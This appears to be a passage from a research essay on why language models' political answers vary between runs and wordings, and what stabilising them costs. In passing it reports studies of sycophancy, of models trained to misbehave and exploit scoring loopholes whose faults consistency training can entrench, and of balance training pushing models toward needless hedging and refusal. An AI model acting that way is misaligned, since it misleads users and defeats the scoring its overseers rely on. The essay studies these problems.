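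Zaller and Feldman (1987), in *Frame of Reference and the Survey Response*, tried to find out what people were thinking when they answered survey questions. In two rounds of interviews about a month apart, they asked Americans about three policy issues, including whether the government should guarantee everyone a standard of living, and had them talk through their reasons. Across the two interviews, about two-thirds of people gave at least one reason on each side of an issue. Zaller and Feldman also describe a man from an earlier study who had plenty of opinions that conflicted with each other. He thought most rich people were undeserving, resented "welfare cheats" and could not decide about guaranteed incomes.

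In *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response*, Zaller and Feldman (1992) argued that most people are conflicted about most political issues and answer survey questions from whichever ideas come to mind at that moment.

Perhaps none of these explanations is enough. Jenke and King (2026), in *Who's to Blame for Survey Instability*, asked people the same two-option questions twice in one survey, a few questions apart. Across 53 surveys, 23.0% of respondents changed their answer. Memory of the first answer does not seem to have affected the second, since none of the 9,472 people in an earlier study with this design mentioned seeing a repeated question. Clearer wording did not significantly reduce the changes. Neither did asking the same preceding question both times, which should have brought similar ideas to mind. Jenke and King attribute much of the instability to randomness in how people make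 decisions.

### What carries over to models

A researcher can ask a model the same question hundreds of times, with memory switched off and nothing changed in between, which Converse and Achen could not do with a voter. That many answers are enough to distinguish a model whose answers split evenly from one whose answers split 77 to 23.

Converse's explanation applies poorly to language models, because the voters who guessed tended to know or care little about the issue, whereas developers train models on vast amounts of political argument. But a forced choice still pressures a model into picking a side when it might otherwise have taken none, just as an interviewer can press someone into giving an opinion on a subject they have never thought about.

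Achen's explanation applies when a question is vague or when a rewording changes its meaning, but not to random sampling. A voter who misreads a question has an opinion that differs from their answer. When a model samples "No" from probabilities of 60% for "Yes" and 40% for "No", there is no hidden "Yes" behind the answer. The model produces all its answers by sampling, including the ones people act on.

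Zaller and Feldman's account fits models best, but the considerations behind a model's answer have different sources than a voter's. A voter may have yesterday's news in mind during an interview, whereas a model starts every run in the same state, so anything that influences its answer must come from the prompt or from words it has already generated in that run. If its reasoning about assisted dying happens to begin with a patient's pain, it may reach a different conclusion than if it begins with pressure from relatives.

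### How much stability a value requires

The strictest version of the premise that values survive irrelevant changes is that a single changed answer proves someone has no relevant value. The human evidence rules this out. Nearly a quarter of Jenke and King's respondents changed their answer, and by that standard they would have had no value relevant to the question they were asked.

Many current models are steadier than this when the prompt stays the same. In the repeated forced-choice tests by Macmillan-Scott and colleagues, even the least steady model, Qwen 3.6 27B, would give opposite answers in at most about 10% of pairs of runs. Jenke and King asked different questions, so the comparison is rough. Moore and colleagues also found that large models were at least as consistent as people, although their method favoured the models.

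A more defensible premise is that a value makes one stance clearly more likely than the other, and that irrelevant changes do not alter which stance is more likely. A model that opposes the death penalty in 85% of runs under every wording can then hold a value that explains its answers, even though two of its runs give different stances about a quarter of the time.

The premise also depends on which changes count as irrelevant. Running the same prompt again or replacing a word with a true synonym is plainly an irrelevant change, while adding a new argument is a relevant one. A change of audience is harder to classify. A doctor may reasonably explain a treatment differently to a child and to a colleague, but a politician who promises opposite policies to different crowds has no stance on the issue.

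Once relevant changes and labelling errors are set aside, the premise that models' stances are unstable holds only for some models on some questions. In the study by Huang and colleagues, for example, flip rates between wordings ranged from 0 to 27% depending on the model and the type of rewrite. These results do not justify a general claim about language models, so the argument has to be made one question at a time.

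### Answers as products of the test

Some sceptics argue that a model's political answers are largely created by the test, so researchers can only make claims about the model in a specific use. Röttger and colleagues reached a similar view after finding that GPT-3.5 agreed with propositions in a questionnaire but argued against them in essays.

More recent evidence comes from work on stated and revealed preferences, economists' terms for what people say they prefer and what their choices imply. Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, compared the two in 24 models, using 16 values such as truthfulness, privacy and justice. They got each model's stated ranking by asking it to compare the values in pairs, and its revealed ranking by having it choose between two actions in 3,000 dilemmas that set the values against each other. They calculated the rank correlation between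 the two rankings, which is 1 if they are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite.

The correlation depended on whether models could avoid choosing. When they had to pick a side in both tests, it varied widely between models and was about 0.2 for Llama 3.1 405B. When they could answer "equal preference" or "depends" only in the stated test, correlations were much higher, at about 0.7 for Llama. When they could give those answers in both tests, correlations for many models fell to around zero or below.

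The rise suggests that forced choices had mixed real priorities with near-ties. Once models could answer neutrally on near-ties, the comparisons they still decided better predicted their choices in the dilemmas, which is evidence for some stable priorities. The later fall is weaker evidence against stable priorities than it looks, because Mahajan and colleagues left neutral answers out of the rankings, and many models gave so many of them that little remained to rank. A correlation near zero then doesn't show that models act against their stated values.

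A question's content also affects the answers too much for the test to fully explain them. In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) gave four small models, each with and without reasoning, choices between two options that scored low, medium or high on four attributes. Neither option was better on all four. One version used public policies, scored on effectiveness, compliance, safety and ease of implementation. Freedman and Toni used each model's choices on 400 problems to estimate how much weight it gave each attribute, then used those weights to predict its choices on 100 new problems. Across all versions, the predictions were right 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

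The models' explanations were less reliable than their choices. The attribute a model named as most important was the most influential one in the fitted formula only 61% of the time. Contradictory reasons are therefore poor evidence that the choices are arbitrary.

The same caution applies to *Incoherent by Design?* by Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026), which reports contradictions in up to 78% of comparisons between a model's answers within a single school of ethics, such as utilitarianism. The researchers translated each answer into formal logic, and either conflicting premises or conflicting verdicts could count as a contradiction. They also varied the moral tension slightly between prompts, so some answers may have differed for good reason. The three models they tested had at most about 20 billion parameters.

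The sceptics are right that researchers should not report a questionnaire result as the stance a model takes in essays or advice until someone has tested those uses. But this objection limits how far the result can be generalised; it does not show that the model has no values.

### Preferences that grow more coherent with scale

The best-known argument that models have real values is *Utility Engineering* by Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025). They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property", and asked 23 models which state in a pair they would prefer. They repeated the questions, swapped the order of the options and pooled the answers.

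Preferences are incoherent if they are circular, with x preferred to y, y to z, and z to x. If a model chose at random within each pair, a quarter of all sets of three outcomes would be circular. The rate fell steeply as models became more capable, and it was below 1% for the largest models.

The researchers also tested whether they could describe each model's choices with a utility, a number that measures how strongly the model favours an outcome. In their formula, the utility of an outcome varies randomly around an average μ with variance σ², and the probability of choosing x over y is

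Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns the gap into a probability. If the averages are 1 apart and both variances are 0.5, the model chooses x 84% of the time. Two runs then disagree 27% of the time. If the averages are equal, they disagree half the time. A model can therefore fit this formula perfectly and still flip often, so the finding does not conflict with the evidence of flips in earlier sections. It conflicts only with the inference from flips to an absence of values.

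Pooling the answers from both orders of the options hides any habit of picking the first one. This probably matters less for the largest models, because a strong habit of this kind pulls pooled answers towards 50%, and these models' pooled answers were the most decisive. A more serious problem is that consistent choices don't have to reflect values. For example, a model that always preferred the option with the longer description would almost never prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

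Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, designed a test that should be harder to pass with only a superficial ordering. If a model prefers moderate economic growth to a new trade agreement, it should also prefer strong growth to that agreement. They took 100 statements from the earlier set and turned each into a ladder of seven versions, from least to most desirable. They then compared every version with the same 30 other statements, 20 times each, at temperature zero. A model passed a comparison if its preference for the ladder statement never fell as the statement improved.

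The 16 model configurations passed 59.5% of comparisons on average, ranging from 10.1% for a base model to 80.1% for Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning. But when the models compared two versions from the same ladder directly, they chose the better one 97.3% of the time.

This test is strict because a fall in preference at any of a ladder's six upward steps fails the comparison. If falls were independent, a pass rate of 59.5% would mean that preference fell at only about 8% of steps. Most comparisons also showed a clear upward trend. But a preference that never changes also passes. Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning had the highest pass rate but the smallest share of comparisons with a clear upward trend (58.0%), so the improvements may have made no difference in some of the comparisons it passed.

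The study also found that larger models did not consistently do better. GPT-5.4 mini outperformed the full GPT-5.4, with and without reasoning. Three versions of one model are too few to overturn a trend across 23 models, but they show that a larger model need not be more coherent. Reasoning raised the pass rate in five of the six models tested both ways, including GPT-5.4, which rose from 41.3% to 58.6%. The exception was GLM-4.5, which fell from 79.5% to 70.7%.

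Ajayi and colleagues report that models did worst on personal freedom and religion, and suggest that the models reproduce real disagreements in their training text. But the test had only three ladders on personal freedom and one on religion, so a few awkward statements may explain these results.

### Values that belong to a context

A model might have steady preferences within one kind of task and different ones in another. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) tested this with five models and more than 1.2 million choices. The models were given the same choices either with no stated purpose or while preparing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script.

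In one experiment, researchers asked models which of two countries was better on some trait, such as having a more interesting culture or being more democratic. The models' choices differed significantly between tasks in 37% of comparisons. For Llama 3.3 70B, which also had a rate of 37%, the researchers ran the same kind of test on paraphrases and temperature changes. Paraphrasing had a significant effect in 10% of tests and temperature in 5%. About 5% of tests would be significant even if temperature had no effect.

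In the other experiment, the models compared 50 outcomes similar to those that Mazeika and colleagues used. The broad order barely depended on the task, with an average rank correlation of 0.96 between tasks, but 60.8% of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two tasks. The outcomes included preventing one death in each of seven world regions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing an AI's self-modification above six of these when the task was a school essay, above two when it was a video script, and above none in the other tasks.

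These results can support two conclusions. Trhlik and colleagues argue that a model has a family of stances, one for each context, and that a test in one context gives limited assurance about another. They also note that "no context" is itself a context, and often an unusual one, which is a problem for studies that treat answers given without context as the model's true position. But the task may have changed what the models were trying to do. Someone who writes a provocative Reddit post and a cautious school essay may choose different examples for each without changing their values. Trhlik and colleagues acknowledge that they can't distinguish a change in a model's preferences from a change in what it infers the user wants.

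Most of these choices weren't about contested policies. For political questions, the results support asking what a model favours in a particular task, and expecting its very general priorities to carry over between tasks better than its fine distinctions.

### A stable distribution of answers

Another possibility is that a model's distribution of answers is stable, even though the individual answers sampled from it vary. In *Do LLMs Have Values?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) take this view. They put 150,000 queries to each of 106 models and mapped the answers onto ten basic values, such as tradition, achievement and self-direction. They describe answers that vary from run to run around a stable centre that resists correction, and they identify a model's values with that centre.

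But a stable distribution of answers isn't enough for a model to have a value, because a model that picks options at random has one too. The distribution also has to depend on what the question is about. Freedman and Toni found that models' choices changed predictably with the options' attributes, which meets this condition in a simple setting.

### Split on euthanasia, constant on cruelty

A general value can also leave a particular issue almost evenly balanced. A model might support legal euthanasia in half of its runs, under every wording, but oppose cruelty in every run. It has no settled stance on euthanasia, but it may still have a value that bears on the question, because opposition to cruelty gives reasons on both sides. Forcing a dying person to endure severe pain is cruel, and so is pressing a frightened patient to accept death.

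We can test whether this value affects the model's answers by changing the facts, but not by repeating the question, since the answers would split evenly with or without the value. The figures below are invented.

| Case put to the model | Support if opposition to cruelty drives the answers | Support if the answers are random |
|---|---|---|
| A terminally ill patient, with no other details | 50% | 50% |
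| Pain that no drug relieves, and a patient who has asked repeatedly | 95% | 50% |
| Mild symptoms, and relatives who press the patient to agree | 5% | 50% |

This applies the logic of the ladders in *Incoherent Values?* to a political question. If a model's support moves in the right direction when the reasons change, that is evidence of a value, even if its answer to the original question is as random as a coin toss.

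A near-even split between two answers also explains some flips after a rewording, but it can't explain the near-certain answers that reversed in Kang's tests of question order. In those cases, the irrelevant change in order influenced the answer more than the question itself did.

What instability rules out therefore depends on its pattern.

| Pattern in repeated tests | What it rules out | What it leaves possible |
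|---|---|---|
| About 50% support under every wording | A settled stance on the issue | A general value that makes the issue a close call |
| About 80% support under every wording | A stance that one answer reliably shows | A clear lean |
| Nearly always "for" in one wording and "against" in an equivalent one | A stance that depends only on the meaning of the question | Steady stances on other questions, or within one format |
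| Support for whichever side the user seems to favour, a tendency Törnberg and Schimmel found | A stance that is independent of the audience | A steady habit of pleasing users, or values on other matters |

None of these patterns shows that a model lacks values altogether. The third and fourth most weaken claims about a model's values on a particular issue, because running the same prompt more times would only make the misleading answer look more reliable.

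### The same answer every time

A developer could train a model to answer every question about the death penalty with the same short statement of opposition. Its flip rate would be zero across runs, paraphrases and languages, so it would be perfectly stable by this field's measures. A printed leaflet is just as stable and has no values, so stability alone does not show that a model has them.

A model's stated opposition to the death penalty can reflect a value even if it came from training. All of a model's tendencies come from training, just as people acquire many of their values from parents and schools. The question is whether the training produced anything beyond the statement. Suppose the model includes execution for murder without comment when a user asks it to draft a criminal code, or ranks two otherwise identical justice systems without considering that one of them executes prisoners.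 Then the training has only taught it to state a position when asked about the topic. If the model instead leaves execution out of the code, ranks the system that uses it lower, and objects more strongly when the risk of executing an innocent person is higher, its opposition works as a value in the sense used here.

Coherence across many answers is stronger evidence of a value than repetition is, but a system can also produce coherence without having a value. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Plausible but Not Valid*, had 37 models fill in workplace questionnaires as if they were particular Lithuanian employees. The simulated employees were more uniform than the real ones and showed relationships between attitudes that were absent from the human data. The best model scored 0.81 for resemblance to the real survey. A statistical formula, which has no attitudes towards an employer, scored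 0.82 just by copying the patterns in other people's answers.

Consistent answers can also be bad. Zhang and colleagues tested GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 on predicting which emoji goes with a tweet. On a scale from 0 to 1, the models scored 0.39 and 0.53 higher for repeating their most frequent answer than for accuracy. The researchers could see the problem because the test had correct answers, but contested political questions have none, so a stance that never changes looks the same in a stability test whether it is well or badly grounded.

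## Ways to make answers more stable and what each costs

Developers and deployers can make a model's political answers more stable by changing how it samples words, asking it several times, retraining it, or telling it not to take sides. Most of these methods reduce either sampling variance or prompt variance, and some reduce one while increasing the other.

### Fixing the draw

The easiest options are to lower the temperature or fix the random seed. Either one removes most variation between runs of the same prompt, but a reworded question can still get the opposite answer.

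Greedy decoding exaggerates a model's lean, while fixed seeds preserve it. Suppose a model has a 70% chance of taking the left-wing side on each of 100 questions. Under greedy decoding, it takes the left-wing side on all 100. With a temperature of 1 and a separate fixed seed for each question, it takes the left-wing side on about 70 and the right-wing side on about 30, and repeats those choices every time. The 30 or so right-wing answers become permanent even though they came up by chance. With either setting, asking again no longer reveals how likely the model was to take the other side.

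Neither setting removes rounding differences, but software that adds numbers in the same order for every batch size does. LMSYS tested such software on Qwen3 8B with 50 trials per test. One prompt that had produced 18 different outputs in normal mode produced a single output with the new software. Processing took 34% longer on average, compared with 62% for the earlier version by Thinking Machines Lab. At 34%, the same chips handle about a quarter fewer requests. The 2025 release also did not support models split across more than two chips, or models such as DeepSeek-V3 that use only part of their network for each word. Because rounding rarely flips a short answer, the slowdown is easier to justify for an auditor who needs to reproduce a result exactly than for someone who only wants steadier stances.

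### Storing answers

A deployer can also save one answer to a question and show it to everyone who asks. This removes all variation between runs and saves computing time. But if the model supports a proposition in 70% of runs, there is a 30% chance that the saved answer is against it. The deployer can avoid this problem by running the question many times and having a person choose a typical answer, which only has to be done once per question.

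Matching questions to saved answers is harder. A system that requires identical text will miss most rewordings. One that matches by meaning will catch more, but it might return a saved "yes" to "Was Russia justified?" when a user asks whether Russia was unjustified. Saved answers also go out of date and don't reflect anything the user said earlier in the conversation.

### A majority vote over several runs

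Instead of showing the first answer, the program can run the same prompt several times and report the stance that most runs take. If each run supports a proposition with a probability of 0.7, the chance that at least three of five runs support it is

10(0.7³)(0.3²) + 5(0.7⁴)(0.3) + 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.84.

Two users who each get the result of a separate vote then disagree 27% of the time (2 × 0.84 × 0.16), down from 42% with single runs. If each run has only a 55% chance of supporting the proposition, a majority of five supports it 59% of the time, and disagreement barely falls, from 49.5% to about 48%. The table shows how often two users would disagree with more runs per vote.

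| Support per run | One run | Vote of 5 | Vote of 15 | Vote of 101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 18% | 2% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 70% | 42% | 27% | 10% | under 0.1% |
| 55% | 49.5% | 48% | 45% | 26% |

Taking a majority vote over several runs works best when the answers are already fairly steady. To bring disagreement between repeated votes below 10%, a deployer needs 15 runs per vote if 70% of runs take the majority stance, but about 260 if only 55% do. More runs require more computation. For essays, the program must also label the stance of each run and choose one essay from the winning side to show.

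Voting also makes the more common answer even more common. If support counts as +1 and opposition as −1, a model that expresses support in 70% of runs averages 0.4 on single runs and 0.67 when each answer is the majority of five runs. Its answers are more consistent, but they lean further toward support, and fewer users see the minority answer.

When different wordings favour different sides, voting increases prompt variance. In the earlier example with four wordings, support was 90%, 80%, 40% and 70%. Taking the majority of five answers to each wording changes these to 99%, 94%, 32% and 84%. Sampling variance falls from 0.175 to 0.104, but prompt variance roughly doubles, from 0.035 to 0.072.

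Experiments also show that voting does not remove the effects of wording. *Framing Matters* (Hwang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested three small models on moral dilemmas, medical triage, court cases and conflicting personal duties, taking a majority vote over samples for each decision. Plain paraphrases still changed 11 to 23% of decisions on average, depending on the model and the part of the prompt that was reworded. Reframed versions, written to favour the option the model had first rejected, changed 28.6%. That figure is harder to interpret because some reframings arguably changed the question. For example, one turned a post with "harmful ideology" into a contested idea that raises an open debate, and a reasonable person might treat those two posts differently.

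### Averaging over paraphrases

To reduce the effect of wording, the program can rewrite the user's question in several ways, run every version and pool the results. Pooling is necessary because if the program just replaced each question with one of the four wordings at random, every user would have the same 70% chance of an answer in support, whatever they typed. Prompt variance would be zero, but two users would still get different answers 42% of the time, partly because each user's wording would be chosen at random.

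Pooling runs across wordings removes both kinds of variation. If the program ran each wording ten times and took a vote over all 40 runs, nearly every user would see support. If it instead used wording C, which has 40% support, for all 40 runs, about 90% of users would see opposition.

Pooling answers across paraphrases takes the most computing time per answer, and it depends on paraphrases that keep the meaning. Replacing "illegal immigrants" with a neutral term, for example, may remove something the user meant to say. Pooling also makes answers more stable only against the kinds of change that the paraphrases include. Alali and colleagues took the majority over three paraphrases, and many stances still changed when they translated the question or added an argument. Debevc and colleagues averaged over 300 prompt combinations, which gives researchers a better estimate of a model's lean than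 any single prompt but doesn't make the answer any user receives more stable.

### Training a model to answer equivalent prompts alike

In consistency training, the developer trains the model to behave the same way on a clean prompt and an altered version of it, rather than teaching it a new answer directly (*Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, 2026). The altered version might paraphrase the prompt or add a remark about what the user believes.

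Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, an opinion paper for a machine-learning conference, argue that developers should make this a general goal of training. Ordinary training scores each answer separately, so it can miss sycophancy, which becomes visible only when someone compares the answers that different users get. One of their proposals is to train the model to maximise

L + λE[φ].

Here L measures the quality of individual answers, φ is 0 when the answers to two related prompts are consistent and −1 when they are not, E[φ] is the average of φ over sampled answers, and λ is the weight given to consistency.

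Applied to stances, this formula also rewards a model for taking the same side on every run. Suppose a model supports a proposition with probability p under both of two wordings, and φ treats opposite sides as inconsistent. The average of φ is then −2p(1 − p), the negative of the flip rate. A model with 55% support under both wordings has no prompt variance, but it can still raise its score from −0.495 to 0 by moving to 100%. Moving support further from 50% raises the score, so training strengthens whichever side is ahead, just as voting does. A developer can avoid this by instead comparing how often each answer occurs under the two wordings. A model with 55% support under both would then get a perfect score, though its answers would still vary from run to run.

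Pres and colleagues acknowledge that a model could avoid contradicting itself by always giving the same overcautious reply, so they recommend combining consistency with rewards for helpful and specific answers. They also acknowledge that too much consistency could make a model rigid where it should respond to context. They do not want perfectly consistent models, and they say that nobody yet knows how much consistency is too much. Someone must also decide which prompts should get the same answer. Pres and colleagues suggest that language models can judge this, but mistakes like those in published paraphrase sets would then become part of the training.

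The experiments in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026) support some of these concerns. They compared four methods of training two small models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, to ignore a suggested answer, such as "I believe the answer is B", placed before a multiple-choice question with a right answer. All four methods reduced how often a wrong suggestion changed the model's answer. On Gemma, two methods removed at least three quarters of the effect and the other two removed about half.

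Correct suggestions lost about as much influence as wrong ones, so the models had learned to give the user's remark less weight rather than to judge whether it was right. Two of the methods also gave little protection when the remark came at the end of the prompt, removing less than a tenth of its effect in both models. One trained version of Gemma seemed to resist suggestions of other letters partly because it chose D on 54% of questions even without a suggestion. On contested questions, the closest equivalent of a correct suggestion is a relevant argument. Training a model to resist users' political pressure might therefore also make it respond less to good reasons, although this experiment did not test that.

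Consistency training can also reinforce a fault the model already has. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) applied seven methods to models they had deliberately trained to misbehave. The training usually reduced some faults, such as exploiting loopholes in how a task is scored, but it reduced sycophancy in only 25% of 174 runs. They point out that their sycophantic models often gave flawed answers even to the clean prompts, and that several methods use those answers as the target. Sycophancy rose by an average of 19.8 percentage points in base versions of Llama 3.1 but barely changed in instruction-tuned versions, so the risk may be lower for finished chatbots. They recommend repeating safety tests after consistency training. A political lean could persist in the same way, because training a model to match its own answers does not push it away from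 the side it usually takes.

The most directly political experiment is *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, which trained Qwen3-14B on about 1,000 prompts to treat matched left-wing and right-wing subjects alike. Rewarding balance alone pushes a model towards hedging and refusal, so the training also rewarded helpfulness. Scores rose from 20.9% to 61.5% for even-handed framing and from 51.6% to 95.1% for helpfulness. Both scores measure how equally the model treats opposing subjects, not how often it changes sides. The training also moved the model's policy preferences towards the centre. It defined balance using left-leaning and right-leaning sample answers that another model wrote, so any slant in those samples would carry over.

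Equal treatment can conflict with personalisation. *Information-Consistent Language Model Recommendations through Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2025) reduced differences in job and investment advice between prompts that referred to gender in different ways, but left open how to combine this with answers tailored to the user.

Another form of training makes a model's behaviour and its description of that behaviour agree. A chatbot might say that it never takes sides on abortion and then take a side. *Self-CTRL* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to close such gaps, but the training can change either the behaviour or the stated rule. The chatbot could become consistent by no longer claiming to be neutral.

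### Telling the model to give both sides or decline

A deployer can add an instruction to the system prompt telling the model to present both sides or decline to take a side. If the model complies, its stance can't flip, because every answer counts as "neither". But it may not comply in every run, and Hwang and colleagues found that simple prompts meant to make models less sensitive to framing made them more sensitive.

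Such instructions can also make answers less useful. Anthropic adds a published instruction on even-handedness to conversations on its Claude website, but not to requests that developers send directly to the model. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* tested Claude Opus 4.7 with and without the instruction. The instruction raised the even-handed framing score from 39.3% to 50.8% but lowered the helpfulness score from 64.3% to 52.4%. The test prompts asked for one-sided text, such as an argument that gun control is wrong, so adding the other side could count as unhelpful. Helpfulness may fall less when a user asks an open question.

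*Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* suggests that many people accept balanced answers. Its 7,434 American participants rated answers on 20 contested issues. The balanced answers had a short paragraph for each side and a closing sentence about trade-offs. Approval of these answers differed by less than 5% on average between the two sides, and it was less than 10% lower than approval of one-sided answers that agreed with the participant. An outright refusal is also stable, but it gives the user no information about the issue.

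### What still varies in a balanced answer

Two balanced answers can leave readers with different impressions. The program still draws each word at random, so the case for a wealth tax may come first in one run and second in another. One answer may mention revenue but not the difficulty of valuing assets, while another does the reverse. The wording can also vary in strength and emphasis. "The tax would raise revenue, but it might drive investment abroad" emphasizes the drawback, and swapping the two halves emphasizes the benefit. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* lists 38 such techniques, including burying a point mid-paragraph, hedging only one side's claims, and writing that one side "noted" something while the other "claimed" it.

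A flip rate would be zero in all these cases. To measure this variation, a researcher can run the same prompt 50 times and record several features of each answer:

- which side comes first, and how many words each side gets
- which facts and arguments appear, using a single list compiled from all 50 answers
- how strongly the answer puts each side's case, as scored by graders who don't know the purpose of the test

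The averages show whether the answers systematically favour one side, and the spread shows how much they vary by chance. Suppose the case for the tax comes first in 35 of the 50 answers. If a coin toss decided the order, the standard error would be about 7 percentage points, so 70% would be strong evidence that the model tends to put that side first. The order is also unstable, since two users would see different sides first about 42% of the time. Graders' scores vary too, so they should score some answers twice.

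Some political bias is hard to see without a comparison. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* gives a model the same request about paired subjects, such as gun control and Second Amendment rights, and has a second model judge the two replies together. Running each request several times would show how much of the difference between replies is due to chance. Approval ratings could also be collected for several answers to each prompt. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* collected only one balanced answer per user prompt, so it can't show whether another run would have pleased one side more.

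A deployer can remove some of this variation with a template that fixes the order of the sides and gives each the same number of points. But if the case for a policy always comes first, any advantage of going first always goes to the same side. Randomising the order balances that advantage across many users, but individual users then get different answers.

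## Whether deployers should reduce the instability or disclose it

A deployer, meaning whoever makes a model available to users, can make the model's political answers more consistent, tell users that the answers vary, have the model stop taking sides, or leave things as they are, and can also combine these options. The right choice depends on what people use the model for and on whether its answers change by chance or because of the prompt.

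Few people ask a chatbot outright how to vote. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports that in a one-week sample of 250,000 conversations, about 0.01% of US conversations with Claude asked whom or what to vote for. That is at most about 25 requests, so the figure is rough. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that people were much more likely to want help deciding in low-profile contests, such as judicial races and ballot measures, where voters probably have little other information to check an answer against.

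### Why a deployer might want steadier answers

Suppose two neighbours ask a chatbot, in the same words, whether to support a rent-control measure, and one gets a case for it while the other gets a case against it. Nothing about the neighbours explains the difference, and a public office that gave advice this way would struggle to defend doing so.

Random variation can be defended on the ground that two people who ask the same question have the same chance of each answer. This defence fails when the answer depends on wording or cues about the user. If a model always supports a policy for people who write "undocumented migrants" and always opposes it for people who write "illegal immigrants", the two groups get opposite answers however often they ask. Equal treatment is therefore a stronger reason to reduce prompt variance than to reduce sampling variance. Lowering the temperature can convert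 sampling variance into prompt variance, so it may make treatment less equal.

Reliability matters most when someone acts on a single answer. When Atkinson and Saproza repeated voters' requests, about 15% of voters got a different party recommendation. The two recommendations can't both be right if the question is which party is closest to the voter's views, though a consistent recommendation can also be wrong.

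Stability also makes audits more useful, because a slant that appears on every run is easier to find and to argue about. If a model supports a proposition in 55% of runs, an auditor who asks once will record "for" or "against" almost by chance. If a user complains that a chatbot argued for one side, the developer may repeat the prompt and see it argue for the other. Newspaper readers can compare copies, but Timoneda points out that chatbots tailor answers to users in private conversations, through a process users can't observe.

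### What a fixed side does at scale

Making a model take the same stance in every run also concentrates its influence on one side. Suppose ten million people ask about rent control, the model supports it in 60% of runs, and 2% of readers move towards the side their answer takes.

| | Readers moved towards support | Readers moved towards opposition | Net shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers vary between runs | 120,000 | 80,000 | 40,000 |
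| Every answer supports | 200,000 | 0 | 200,000 |

Removing the variation makes the net shift five times as large, even though the model's underlying support for rent control has not increased. In general, if p is the share of runs in support, varying answers produce 2p − 1 times the net shift of a fixed "for". The difference is greatest near an even split. At 51% support, varying answers produce only 2% of the net shift that the model would produce if greedy decoding fixed its answer at "for".

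The 2% figure is invented, but Timoneda cites experiments in which conversations with AI systems changed people's candidate preferences and policy attitudes. A fixed answer also means that any mistake in the model's reasoning reaches everyone who asks.

This argument applies mainly to locking in one side, and only weakly to other ways of reducing instability. A model that gives both sides in every answer is consistent without pushing everyone in one direction. Leaving the answers alone doesn't remove the influence either, since the 60% model still moves 40,000 more people one way than the other.

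### Variation as a reflection of disagreement

Reasonable people disagree about contested questions, so perhaps a model's answers should differ too. Sorensen and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, distinguish three ways for a model to represent many views:

- Overton pluralism, named after the range of opinions that a society treats as acceptable, puts the reasonable answers together in one reply.
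- Steerable pluralism lets someone choose a perspective, which the model then follows faithfully.
- Distributional pluralism means giving each answer as often as some population would give it.

Only distributional pluralism calls for different answers to the same prompt. If 60% of a country supports a policy, a model that matches the country supports it in 60% of runs, and two of its runs disagree 48% of the time. For this model, a high flip rate is a sign of accuracy. Sorensen and colleagues also report evidence that standard alignment training can move a model's answers further from the distribution of human answers, so training for consistency could worsen that match.

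But variation counts as distributional pluralism only if someone has checked it against a population. How often a model gives each answer depends on its training text, raters' preferences and sampling settings, and need not match public opinion anywhere. Gemini, for example, recommended the AfD to German voters far more often than their own positions implied. Even a perfect match would help only someone who sees many answers, such as a survey researcher. A user who asks once gets one opinion, with no sign of how common it is.

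Steerable pluralism lets users choose the perspective a model answers from, so it does not excuse a model that guesses one for them. Someone who asks for the conservative case against a carbon tax wants that perspective, but someone whose stored memories mention a church and a pickup truck may want an ordinary answer. Bućan and colleagues require that authorised instructions change a model's answers predictably, symmetrically and visibly. Sycophancy based on guesses about the user is not visible to that user.

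### Is a model that flips evenly neutral?

A model that supports a proposition in half of its runs and opposes it in the other half has no overall lean. Across millions of users, its answers push almost equally in both directions, so the model counts as neutral on questions such as whether a chatbot tilted a referendum.

Even if a model splits evenly across runs, each user reads a case for only one side, often a fluent and confident one, and cannot tell that model from one that always takes that side. Asking again helps less than users might expect, because three runs of an evenly split model all agree a quarter of the time.

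A user's answers don't reliably balance out over a normal amount of use either. Suppose someone asks about ten issues, and each answer is equally likely to be left-wing or right-wing. The chance of getting five of each is 25%. About 34% of users would get at least seven answers on the same side, and they could reasonably conclude that the chatbot was partisan. Similarly, a broadcaster that showed half its viewers a film supporting a policy and the other half a film opposing it would be balanced across its whole audience, but few viewers would call it impartial.

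An average near the centre can therefore hide the answers users receive. Bućan and colleagues cite work by Aldahoul and colleagues (2025) in which extreme stances on particular topics cancelled out, producing moderate overall positions. A commenter on the forum post *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias* argues that a model in the exact middle of a political compass might just be biased towards centrism, and recommends that evaluations examine how a model reaches such a score.

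### Taking no side

Giving both sides avoids the problems of a fixed stance and of a random one, and two of the largest developers now say they aim to do this. OpenAI counts it as bias when a model presents political opinions as its own. Anthropic says in *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) that it trains Claude to treat different political viewpoints with equal depth.

Some evidence suggests that users like more neutral answers. In research described by Stanford Graduate School of Business, Andrew Hall and two coauthors found that users overwhelmingly saw a left-leaning slant in some of the most popular models. A small change to the prompt made many of the models more neutral, and more users trusted the new answers. The approval ratings for balanced answers in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* are consistent with this finding.

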